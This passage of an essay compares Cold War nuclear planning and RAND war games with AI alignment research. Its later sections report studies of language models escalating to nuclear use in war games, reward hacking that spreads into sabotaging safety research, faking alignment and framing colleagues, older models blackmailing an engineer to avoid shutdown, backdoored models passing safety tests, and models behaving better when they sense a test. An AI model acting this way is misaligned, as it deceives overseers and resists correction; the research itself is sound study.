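One explanation for the excess is that the planners had a bad proxy. Kistiakowsky found that they had followed their directives. The directives rewarded blast damage and at least one weapon reaching each target, and did not penalize anything beyond that. Aurand recalled Kistiakowsky saying that 80 percent of the overkill came from the order to give Soviet nuclear forces top priority and inflict heavy damage on them.

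Another possibility is that the planners were hedging. Missiles were new, and Burke himself thought it probably reasonable to back each one up with a bomber until there was more data. The plan also made no specific allowance for American bases destroyed before their bombers took off, so a force that looks excessive for a first strike might be modest for retaliation. If a Soviet attack left only two of the four bombers in the earlier example, assurance would fall from 97 to 84 percent.

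But the staff were less cautious when they calculated how much fallout would reach friendly countries. They assumed that only one weapon would explode at each aim point, and they left out the fallout from Soviet weapons. Someone preparing for the worst would have assumed that several would explode. Caution therefore explains the large number of weapons better than it explains these assumptions.

The last explanation is service interest. Power was setting requirements for forces he commanded, and Burke expected the size of the target list to largely determine future force levels. Power had assured Kistiakowsky that nobody would use the plan to argue for larger forces. Eisenhower thought that if Power had said so, he was "crazy", because the plan called for more forces and anyone who believed in it ought to ask for them. In *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), the historian David Rosenberg concluded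 that Eisenhower had come to see the plan as a possible "engine generating escalating force requirements".

The critics also had interests at stake. The Navy was building the Polaris submarines that Eisenhower now admired, and Blackburn, a Navy planner, wrote his paper to recruit the Army as an ally, partly by making arguments about budgets. Kistiakowsky had less to gain, so his agreement with the admirals about damage criteria is stronger evidence than their agreement with one another.

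The damage requirement also did not determine the size of the attack by itself. *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS*, by Blouin and Ingelido, records that Power's staff adopted a rule in September 1960 to schedule only as many weapons as the desired destruction required. But under the same rules, forces that needed time to prepare would raise reliability on targets the alert force had already struck and add less important targets. The finished plan used every weapon the commanders had committed. Blackburn called it an "open ended capabilities plan", one that starts from the available weapons and finds targets for them.

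A planner can stop once a 90 percent requirement is met, so the formula doesn't explain why Power's staff went further. Service interest could explain it, as could the belief of General Nathan Twining, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that any error should be on the safe side.

The response to the criticism is the best evidence for self-interest. Planners who had merely used a mistaken measure should have been glad to learn of the mistake. But Power told the Joint Chiefs in February 1961 that the existing guidance was good enough for the next plan, and repeated this in June. That August, after the Navy sent him the results of its own war game of SIOP-62, he stopped his staff's manual war games and had the information destroyed. His stated reason was that civilian organizations had taken part in the Navy's game and might have compromised secrets.

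The Joint Chiefs issued new guidance in October anyway. The next plan offered five options, some designed to spare cities, and let a president withhold attacks on China. One insider later called them "five choices for massive retaliation", and the National Security Archive dates fundamental change to the late 1970s. Eden's frames could explain some of this delay, since people who sincerely think in terms of blast will also resist correction. But the frames don't explain why the staff found a use for every available weapon. The proxy explains how the excess got into the plan, and self-interest was probably the main reason it stayed.

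### Are institutions already misaligned optimizers?

In December 2017, two science-fiction writers argued that corporations already behave like the machine with the wrong goal that people fear. Ted Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that covers the world with strawberry fields because its goal is to pick strawberries. Chiang thought this sounded like a technology company, which pursues growth and market share regardless of the consequences. He wrote that executives can step back and ask whether they should continue, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it. Charles Stross, in a talk called *Dude, You Broke the Future!*, described corporations as very old, slow AIs that pursue money much as the machine in a well-known thought experiment pursues paperclips.

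Chiang also concluded that technologists fear such an AI because they imagine it behaving like their own companies. This may explain the fear, but it is no reason to think the fear is mistaken. If companies with human managers already do what Chiang says, a more capable system with a similar goal should worry people more.

SIOP-62 extends the argument to a government, an organization that can evidently produce a result most of its senior people, asked individually, would call too much. Hardly anyone outside the Air Force defended the plan's level of destruction, and the President thought it excessive, yet the plan took effect on schedule. Burke recorded "great pressure to approve" it at the December meeting in Omaha, where the commanders had not studied the plan and the target list was not yet available. He approved it himself, as an improvement on earlier plans.

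The usual objection to the comparison is that institutions are slower than the AI systems people worry about, internally divided and made of people. Division clearly mattered in this case. Power could not keep Kistiakowsky out of his headquarters, and the Navy ran its own analysis and circulated the results. A corporation or an air force also does not search for ways to maximize a single objective. Power's staff disagreed about methods, bargained over points and redid machine calculations by hand. "Optimizer" describes that process loosely, and it fits best in the assignment of weapons to aim points, where there was a score to reach.

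Institutional slowness is less of a safeguard than it seems. The arguments over SIOP-62 took months, but the plan would have run in hours, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy there was no effective way to rework it quickly once someone had ordered it. Kaysen also pointed out that if SAC launched its bombers on a false alarm and recalled them at the last moment, they would need about eight hours on the ground before they were ready again. He feared that officials who knew this would be reluctant to admit that the alarm was false. A slow institution had built a plan that was hard to correct when correction would matter most, which is close to the AI argument's fifth premise.

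Shoup objected to the plan and Eisenhower was alarmed by it, reactions that no formula in the plan would have produced. But the people involved also brought a rivalry with the Navy and a wish for more bombers, motives that a trained model need not have. Chiang and Stross are right that an organization can pursue a measured goal further than its principal wants, but SIOP-62 did so partly because of ambition, and the AI argument predicts the same result without it. The case also can't show whether the people involved would have been enough of a safeguard in a crisis, since no president ever ordered the plan carried out.

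## What human judgment adds to a stated objective: evidence from war games

General Shoup objected to killing millions of Chinese in a war that wasn't theirs, although the damage requirements for SIOP-62 did not rule it out. People often supply what an instruction omits. Economists and legal scholars study instructions with such gaps as *incomplete contracts*, agreements that don't specify what should happen in every case. War games offer some evidence of whether people still fill these gaps when the instructions concern nuclear weapons, and whether language models fill them too.

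### How people complete a contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward with an employment contract. A complete contract would fix the worker's reward for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because the parties can't imagine every case, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, since the buyer doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas and the seller doesn't mean to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop.

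The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each one. When a vase of water later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward depends only on boxes. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases.

Suppose a worker earns $1 for each box she moves, and going around a vase means she moves five fewer boxes a day. By the written terms, she should take the straight path and earn the extra $5. But she expects that if she broke the vase, she would owe $50 in damages and perhaps lose her job or her self-respect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call obligations like avoiding the vase *implied terms*. Courts, employers and custom add them to what the parties wrote, and both parties know this when they sign.

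A rule about vases would not solve the robot's problem. If the boxes hold medical equipment that patients urgently need, nobody minds a broken vase, unless the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think an AI system needs the ability to predict which actions the people around it would condemn, and the ability to treat that condemnation as a reason against acting. o3's cheating in METR's tests suggests that a system can have the first ability without the second.

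The comparison is weaker for war games. The worker avoids the vase partly because somebody may punish her, but nobody punishes a player for destroying an imaginary city. If players hold back anyway, they must have been inclined to restraint before the game or found a reason for it while playing.

### RAND's two Cold War games

In the mid-1950s, two divisions of RAND each built a game of international politics called the Cold War Game. In *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, the political scientist John Emery uses RAND's archives to compare the two.

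Alexander Mood and Olaf Helmer, of the mathematics division, wanted a game with fixed rules and measurable quantities so that they could test strategies scientifically. Their players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities. The players traded, made alliances, sabotaged one another and fought, and recorded their positions on pegboards that everyone could see. Helmer said that a human player "acts as something like an analogue computer". He welcomed political experts when setting up the model but wanted no intuitive judgment during play.

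The rules fixed the effects of a hydrogen bomb in advance:

| Attack | Capital lost | Population lost | Military forces lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: attacker not yet hit that year, target not hit the year before | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Level 2: otherwise | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Level 3: all cases | 60% | 40% | 30% |

A quarter of the target's effective population also had to spend the next year on emergency service. In the game, deaths were therefore a loss of resources.

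The mathematicians' game led to nuclear war several times. In one play, the United States and the Soviet Union bombed each other in their early moves, and then the third player, an invented Middle East, occupied them both. The final round began in the present and ended in atomic war after about two simulated years.

Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and two colleagues in the social science division thought this design ignored most of what matters in politics, so they built a rival. Teams of specialists played the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. They could propose in writing any move their government could really make, and a referee could ask why they chose it and what they expected to happen. The game had no score, and referees judged the results of each move. A separate committee played "Nature", introducing famines, popular unrest and the deaths of leaders.

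The game ran four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two rounds were trials of a few days each. The third took four weeks, and the fourth occupied thirteen people, including three senior diplomats, almost full time for a month. Andrew Marshall, who had co-written the economists' 1951 paper on criteria, helped write the rules and served as a referee. Herman Kahn was a consultant.

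Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds of the game. W. P. Davison, who wrote a summary of the experiments, recalled "a sense of crushing responsibility" that sometimes made the game exhausting. People who had called for bold policies in their publications usually became cautious once they had to make the decisions. In one round, the Soviet team modernized its forces while avoiding aggressive moves. This divided the NATO players, who came to doubt their whole plan for a war in Europe as they grew more aware of how many people an atomic war there would kill.

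### Was it conscience?

Emery attributes the difference to realism. Players in the social scientists' games felt the weight of their decisions, which engaged their moral judgment even though they didn't use moral language. Players in the mathematicians' games saw only percentages, so nothing prompted them to think about the victims. Emery's argument is close to Rapoport's remark about chess pieces with living souls, but Emery blames the design of the game for the players' detachment.

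Emery concedes that the cautious players may just as well have been protecting themselves. He replies that self-interest alone should have produced restraint in both games. But that follows only if the two games gave players the same interests, and the table above suggests they did not. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of capital and use the first two levels of attack. The country that strikes first destroys 50 units and loses 30 in the reply, so it ends with 70 and its enemy with 50. If it waits and the enemy strikes first, it ends with 50 and the enemy with 70. A player who expected an attack therefore had a reason to attack first, like Schelling's homeowner facing the burglar. At the third level, the losses are the same whoever strikes first. Self-interest could therefore have led players to use the bomb in one game and hold back in the other.

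The social scientists' instructions also built in some restraint. Every team except the American one had to act as it thought its real government would, and no government had used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Referees could reject moves they judged infeasible. The players also differed. One game drew on regional specialists and diplomats, and nobody assigned people to the games at random.

The evidence about the players in the mathematicians' game is thin. Recordings of the game survive, but RAND has no machine that can play them. Emery acknowledges that the players' reasons for using the bomb so readily are uncertain. The players may not have taken the game seriously, or may have been testing its limits.

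Later games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, modelled on the social scientists' design, are better evidence because there were more of them. Reid Pauly, whose study Emery discusses, examined 26 from between 1958 and 1972 and found that players used nuclear weapons in only two. In a survey of 77 participants in such games, about 65 percent reported extreme or intense emotional involvement, which supports Emery's view that the design moved people. But the players mostly talked about deterrence, reputation, and whether the weapons would be useful, and rarely argued that nuclear weapons were immoral.

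Emery answers that the technical language of strategy kept moral reasons private. This may be true, but it makes his explanation hard to test, because it fits players who never mention morality as well as those who do. The players' worry about how allies, the public and their peers would react is more informative. Such worry can restrain even a player who feels no moral horror. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this kind of expected condemnation fills the gaps in a contract.

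Human players are evidently not enough to guarantee restraint, since there were people on both sides of the mathematicians' nuclear wars.

### Language models as national leaders

*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models, all long since superseded, in a simulated war game. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' answers. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether people would have been more reluctant than the models to use nuclear weapons.

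Payne ran the best-known experiment at King's College London. In each of his 21 games, two models chose their actions simultaneously. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright. The rules tracked military strength but gave no score for lives. The setup is close to the one Wiener imagined, in which a machine learns to win a war game on points.

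King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that 95 percent of the games saw tactical nuclear use and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The models differed:

| Model | Games at "limited nuclear use" or above | Games at "strategic nuclear threat" or above | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
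| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use may be somewhat too high, because they count every choice at or above that rung of the ladder, and two of the higher rungs are only threats to destroy cities. The last column includes simulated accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of raising it by one to three rungs. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

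The prompts pushed the models strongly toward using nuclear weapons. One included a warning of an imminent nuclear attack and the line "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Another described the nuclear taboo as justified but stated that a nation facing annihilation must consider all options. A model that used nuclear weapons in these scenarios was nearly doing what the prompt recommended. Claude, however, noticed in the imminent-attack scenario that its intelligence reports had significant gaps, and it opened one game by returning its forces to their starting positions.

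GPT-5.2 changed most between scenarios. In games with no deadline except a 40-turn limit, it reached the tactical threshold 17 percent of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, with victory going to whoever held more territory, it reached the threshold every time and won six of eight. Its explanation for one late nuclear strike was that it was losing "on the only victory metric (territory)". The deadline games also had different scenarios, so Payne can't be sure the deadlines caused the change.

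Even in that strike, however, GPT-5.2 specified military targets and excluded population centres, although the rules did not reward this restraint. It seems to have supplied an implied term of its own besides territory. The term was weak, since it narrowed the nuclear attack without preventing it. Payne suspects that the restraint comes from training on human ratings, but he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI.

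### What the critics dispute

Some critics think the design of Payne's game produced its result. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on LessWrong, objects that aggression was associated with winning and that the accident rule forced sudden escalation. It adds that the models stopped short of nuclear attacks on population centres in over 95 percent of games. If we count only deliberate choices, they did so in 20 of 21 games. This reassuring figure of about 95 percent comes from the same data as the alarming 95 percent.

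Others deny that such games predict real decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no political leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine, or follow its advice against their own judgment. It notes that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons, and that a study of over 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none about nuclear decisions. It argues that the greater danger is that AI will lead people into war by fuelling an arms race, spreading deception and shortening the time they have to think. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence institute, also finds that abstract games between models give limited insight into real escalation.

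These are strong objections to reading the 95 percent figure as a forecast, and Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. They matter less to whether a capable system fills in what its objective leaves out, because an artificial game can still test that.

Another objection is that models learn to escalate from their training text. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think this text contains far more reasoning about coercion and nuclear war than about de-escalation. On this view, a model that escalates may be reproducing Cold War strategy. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, saw something similar in a set of Napoleonic war games, where France always invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game.

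### Objective, player or setting

League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, came closest to changing only the objective. They placed two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border crisis and let the models set their own aims. The countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

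Most people given that objective would assume it excluded nuclear war, just as the worker assumes she shouldn't break the vase, but the models' play apparently didn't reflect that limit. League and Dawson suspect that escalation in such games comes more from the objective than from the model, but they ran each version only a few times and say their results can't settle the question. Their models also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, which could explain why the first two versions escalated so much less than his games.

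*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, without an opponent or a score. The models advised a country in 76 crisis scenarios, choosing among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers, but recommended threats in 8 to 22 percent.

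The contrast with Payne's 95 percent is smaller than it looks, because he counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision independently carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one use would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

or nearly half. To reach 95 percent, the chance per decision would have to be about 9 percent. That still suggests more willingness to use nuclear weapons in Payne's setting, but some of the difference comes from his counting strategic threats as well.

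Results also depend on which model is playing. In Payne's alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns. In the benchmark, the share of answers in which the model threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

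Jensen and colleagues also changed one detail of a scenario at a time. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear answers was 31 percent when the country was North Korea and 10 percent when it was the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share by at most 8 percentage points. The difference between countries may reflect some knowledge of norms. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Touchent found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

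The models' restraint was also unreliable. For 24 percent of the crisis prompts, a model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. People might be inconsistent too, but Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison.

The evidence suggests that nuclear restraint depends more on the objective and the setting than on whether the player is human. RAND's mathematicians used nuclear weapons readily in a game whose rules could reward striking first, while its social scientists avoided them in a game that had no score and kept the consequences in view. GPT-5.2 held back when there was no deadline and escalated when territory held at the deadline decided the winner. People do consider things that a stated objective omits, but mainly when the situation reminds them to. Models sometimes do the same, but less reliably.

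Nobody has yet given experts and models the same nuclear game, once with a score for territory and once without. League and Dawson propose doing the models' half of that experiment with a few hundred runs of one fixed model, with and without a stated goal. Until someone runs both halves, the RAND games offer only a suggestive comparison, because the rules, the players and the realism all changed at once.

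## Institutions and trained models: where objectives come from and how they are corrected

GPT-5.2's restraint in attacking cities in Payne's war games presumably came from its training, since the rules did not reward it. The planners of SIOP-62 also brought to their work habits and loyalties that were not in their directives. How similar the two cases are depends on how a model gets its aims and what people can do when those aims are wrong.

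### How training shapes a model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on up to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Nobody writes a network's rules. *Off Target* (2026), a paper on AI alignment from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), contrasts such networks with conventional software, whose explicit rules engineers can trace.

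In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. The network can then continue almost any kind of writing, including a story about a murderous computer. Next, developers train it on examples of good answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, this last stage changes the parameters after each attempt at a task by

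α × R × ∇ log p

Here R is the reward, p is the probability the network gave to the actions it took, and α is a small number that sets the step size. The term ∇ log p is the direction to move the parameters to make those actions more likely.

Suppose a network has one parameter, θ, and goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). θ starts at zero, so the network goes right half the time. On its first attempt it goes right and earns a reward of 10. If α is 0.1, the formula raises θ by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5, or 0.5, and the probability of going right rises to 62 percent. If it had gone left and earned nothing, θ would not have changed. After enough attempts the network will nearly always go right.

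The reward enters the formula only as a number, with no description of why the action was good. Suppose the designer wants the agent to reach a coin, and running right leads to the coin on every training level. An agent that aims for the coin and one that aims to run right then take the same actions, earn the same reward and get the same change in their parameters, so even a perfect reward can't favour one aim over the other. Which aim the agent acquires depends on which is easier for that kind of network to learn.

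### The agent that ran right

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It earned 10 points for collecting the coin and none for anything else, so the reward was exactly what the designers wanted. The computer generated many different levels, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall.

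The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, which happens when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. The reward in CoinRun was sound, unlike the badly chosen one in CoastRunners.

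A test score can make the failure look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent that collected the coin in 59 percent of levels. A program that cycled blindly between running right and jumping right collected it in 55.5 percent, because the coin was often in its path. The agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found a surprisingly small remedy. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much better at seeking it. If an agent that only runs right still hits a random coin about half the time, the improvement came from a loss of roughly 1 percent of its total reward in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

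The researchers knew which coincidence to break because they had arranged it themselves, so a critic could blame the problem on careless training alone. That criticism is harder to make of someone who trains a model on thousands of kinds of office work, because they have no list of everything that happens to go with a good result.

Another of their games shows how an agent can come to pursue a means for its own sake. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was sensible. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

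### Why a RAND criterion could not fail this way

R-173 ranked bombers by an explicit ratio. If the ratio, the data and the arithmetic had all been right, the top-ranked bomber would have been the best one. Any error in the ranking had to come from one of those three, and RAND's economists found one in the ratio. The calculation had no aims of its own that could differ from the ratio.

In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was correct and the agent collected it reliably in training, but the agent still learned a different aim. This is a mismatch between the objective and the optimizer's aim, whereas the criterion problem is a mismatch between the objective and what the principal wants. Hitch's advice to replace a bad measure doesn't help here because the measure was already correct.

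RAND's calculations sometimes went wrong for reasons other than the criterion. Paxson, for example, overestimated how often fighters would shoot down bombers. That was a false belief about the world, and a comparison with the wartime records exposed it. Checking the CoinRun agent's behavior on its training levels could not have exposed its error, because on those levels it did what the designers wanted.

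The contractors in Wohlstetter's story, who treated the compactness of air bases as a goal, are a closer parallel to a model with a learned objective. They were people working in an organization, so learned objectives should be compared with institutions and their staff rather than with the formulas they used.

### Learning to cheat, and learning more than that

Unlike the small network trained on CoinRun, a language model can understand its instructions, but training can still teach it behavior that nobody intended. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested what such a model learns when its training rewards cheating. Jose and Stastny (2026) describe the design in *Shallow Beliefs* and repeat it on a smaller scale. The Anthropic researchers told the model about some ways to exploit the tests on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those exploits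 worked. The model learned to use them. It also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be better aligned than it was, although the training tasks only asked it to write code. According to CNAS, after standard safety training the models behaved well on prompts like those used in that training but stayed misaligned on other tasks.

When the training prompt described the cheating as acceptable, a technique researchers call *inoculation prompting*, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that cheating against the rules also teaches a model that it is the kind of system that breaks rules, whereas a model that has permission learns only how to cheat.

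Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating almost every time by the end. The researchers averaged ten measures of misbehaviour into a score, where higher is worse. One measure was whether the model would frame a human colleague for breaking securities rules so that the firm would expand the AI's role. Models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Those trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Another team's replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, so the remedy may depend on the model or the tasks.

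Jose and Stastny also tried to supply the permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model then passed every test of belief, describing reward hacking favourably, defending that view in debates and approving of its own exploits. But after the same training on faulty coding problems, the treated models scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every untreated run. A model's stated beliefs can therefore be a poor guide to how later training will change it.

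Unlike CoinRun, this case began with a specification error, because the reward could be obtained by cheating. But that error doesn't explain why the model went on to frame colleagues, which none of the coding tasks rewarded, so the model had learned something broader than the reward.

### Teaching a model the reasons

Training can also produce good behaviour in situations that its examples don't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from a failure in older Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the safety training for those models had consisted of ordinary chats in which they couldn't use tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in an unfamiliar situation the models acted as their pretraining text suggested an AI in a dramatic story would. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when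 the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios, which offered it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
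| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI resists them and explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises users on the users' own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The surprising result is in the second row, where the rate barely fell even though every example showed the right action in a situation very like the test. As in CoinRun, a model could imitate those refusals while learning only to avoid one recognizable kind of trap. Explaining the action rules out some of the other lessons a model could draw from the action alone.

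The training set in the last row did not tempt the AI, and it worked as well as a set 28 times larger. The quality of the reasoning also mattered. Misbehaviour rose to 19 percent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

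Anthropic was testing its own older models in fictional settings, and a model that gives good reasons may still not act on them. But Kutasov and colleagues ran separate automated audits. Training directly on cases like the test lowered the test score without improving the audit results, while the model trained on giving advice did better on both. This makes it less likely that the advice training taught the model only to pass the test.

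### A model that considers its own training

The methods so far assume that a model doesn't take its training into account. Højmark and Newman (2026) report an exception in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. While reading transcripts of standard tests at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, they found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its answers and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. The model factored this into its decision. The researchers had not tried to provoke such reasoning, and the test environments did not mention training or future models.

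In Højmark and Newman's examples, the model seemed to be protecting aims it thought its developers wanted. But a model with bad aims could reason the same way and behave well until training ended. Their best guess is that this kind of reasoning grew out of elaborate reasoning during reinforcement learning about how graders award scores. The transcripts show that a model can consider its effect on its own training without being prompted to, but they are much weaker evidence that it could steer that training successfully.

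Models' awareness of being tested already makes their behaviour harder to measure. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's hardly changed. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds, people who test such a model may see it behave better than it usually does.

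### Five points of comparison

| | The planners of SIOP-62 | A trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the objective | The President and the Defense Department, in a policy that planners interpreted | Developers, through text, examples and rewards, though nobody chose everything the model learned |
| Where it is held | In directives, scoring rules, careers and people's minds | In parameters that every copy shares |
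| Whether anyone can read it | Directives yes, motives only by inference | Instructions and rewards yes, the learned objective only by inference |
| Who can refuse or dissent | Commanders, advisers and rival services | The model, its users and its developer's staff |
| How fast an error spreads | Over years, through training and handbooks | At once, to every copy |

Gates's draft put the damage requirements in writing, where a historian can find them. A developer also writes down what it wants, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution, but training then has to turn that text into behaviour. Habits can also carry over from one model to the next. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the targets developers set for present models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. It notes that OpenAI writes its specification to apply only up to three months ahead.

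An institution's objective is clearly easier to read than a trained model's. Investigators can compare the damage criteria with the President's wishes, as Kistiakowsky did. Researchers can ask a model what it has learned, but Jose and Stastny's models gave reassuring answers. They can test it, but Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave only after a particular trigger, and according to CNAS, these models passed standard safety tests and kept the hidden behaviour through further safety training. They can also read a model's written reasoning, which is how Højmark and Newman made their discovery. However, OpenAI found that by the end of one kind of training, a model's reasoning about tests had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training.

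Dissent matters because people make different mistakes. If five reviewers each independently have an even chance of noticing an error, at least one will notice it 97 percent of the time. Five copies of one model that share a blind spot may do no better than one copy. Shoup, Burke and Kistiakowsky had different training and interests, and each saw something in SIOP-62 that Power's staff had missed or ignored.

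### Rules that become ends

The way institutions behave weakens the contrast on the first point. In his 1940 essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality", the sociologist Robert Merton argued that an organization needs its officials to act predictably, so it rewards strict obedience to regulations with regular raises, promotion by seniority and pensions. Officials come to care about the rules themselves, and when an unforeseen case arises, they apply the rule even though doing so defeats its purpose. Merton called this a displacement of goals.

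His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. The Department of Labor ruled that Balchen could not become an American citizen because his time in Antarctica, on an American expedition, had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence in the United States.

Merton's account has the same structure as the game with keys and chests. In ordinary cases, following the rule serves the purpose, so rewarding one also rewards the other. The official acquires the habit of following the rule, and the difference between rule and purpose appears only in an unusual case. Merton borrowed the example of chickens trained to come for food when a bell rings. The bell is a reliable sign of food throughout the training, but it can later be used to call them to slaughter.

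Institutions, like trained models, can therefore acquire objectives that nobody set for them, and not only through ambition. The planners Eden describes, who went on counting only blast damage, are a similar case.

Institutions and models still differ in how people can deal with a displaced goal. The official who turned Balchen away was following a published rule, so anyone could read it, see that it did not suit the case and ask for an exception. The official could also have explained the purpose of the residence requirement. A model may be able to explain a rule's purpose just as well, as o3 did when METR asked about its plans, but no published rule states what o3 was actually following when it cheated.

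### Cheating that spreads between agents

The contrast also weakens because groups of AI agents behave in some ways like staff. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade using tricks to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

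When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed teammates' earlier work and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw a cheat that the check had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

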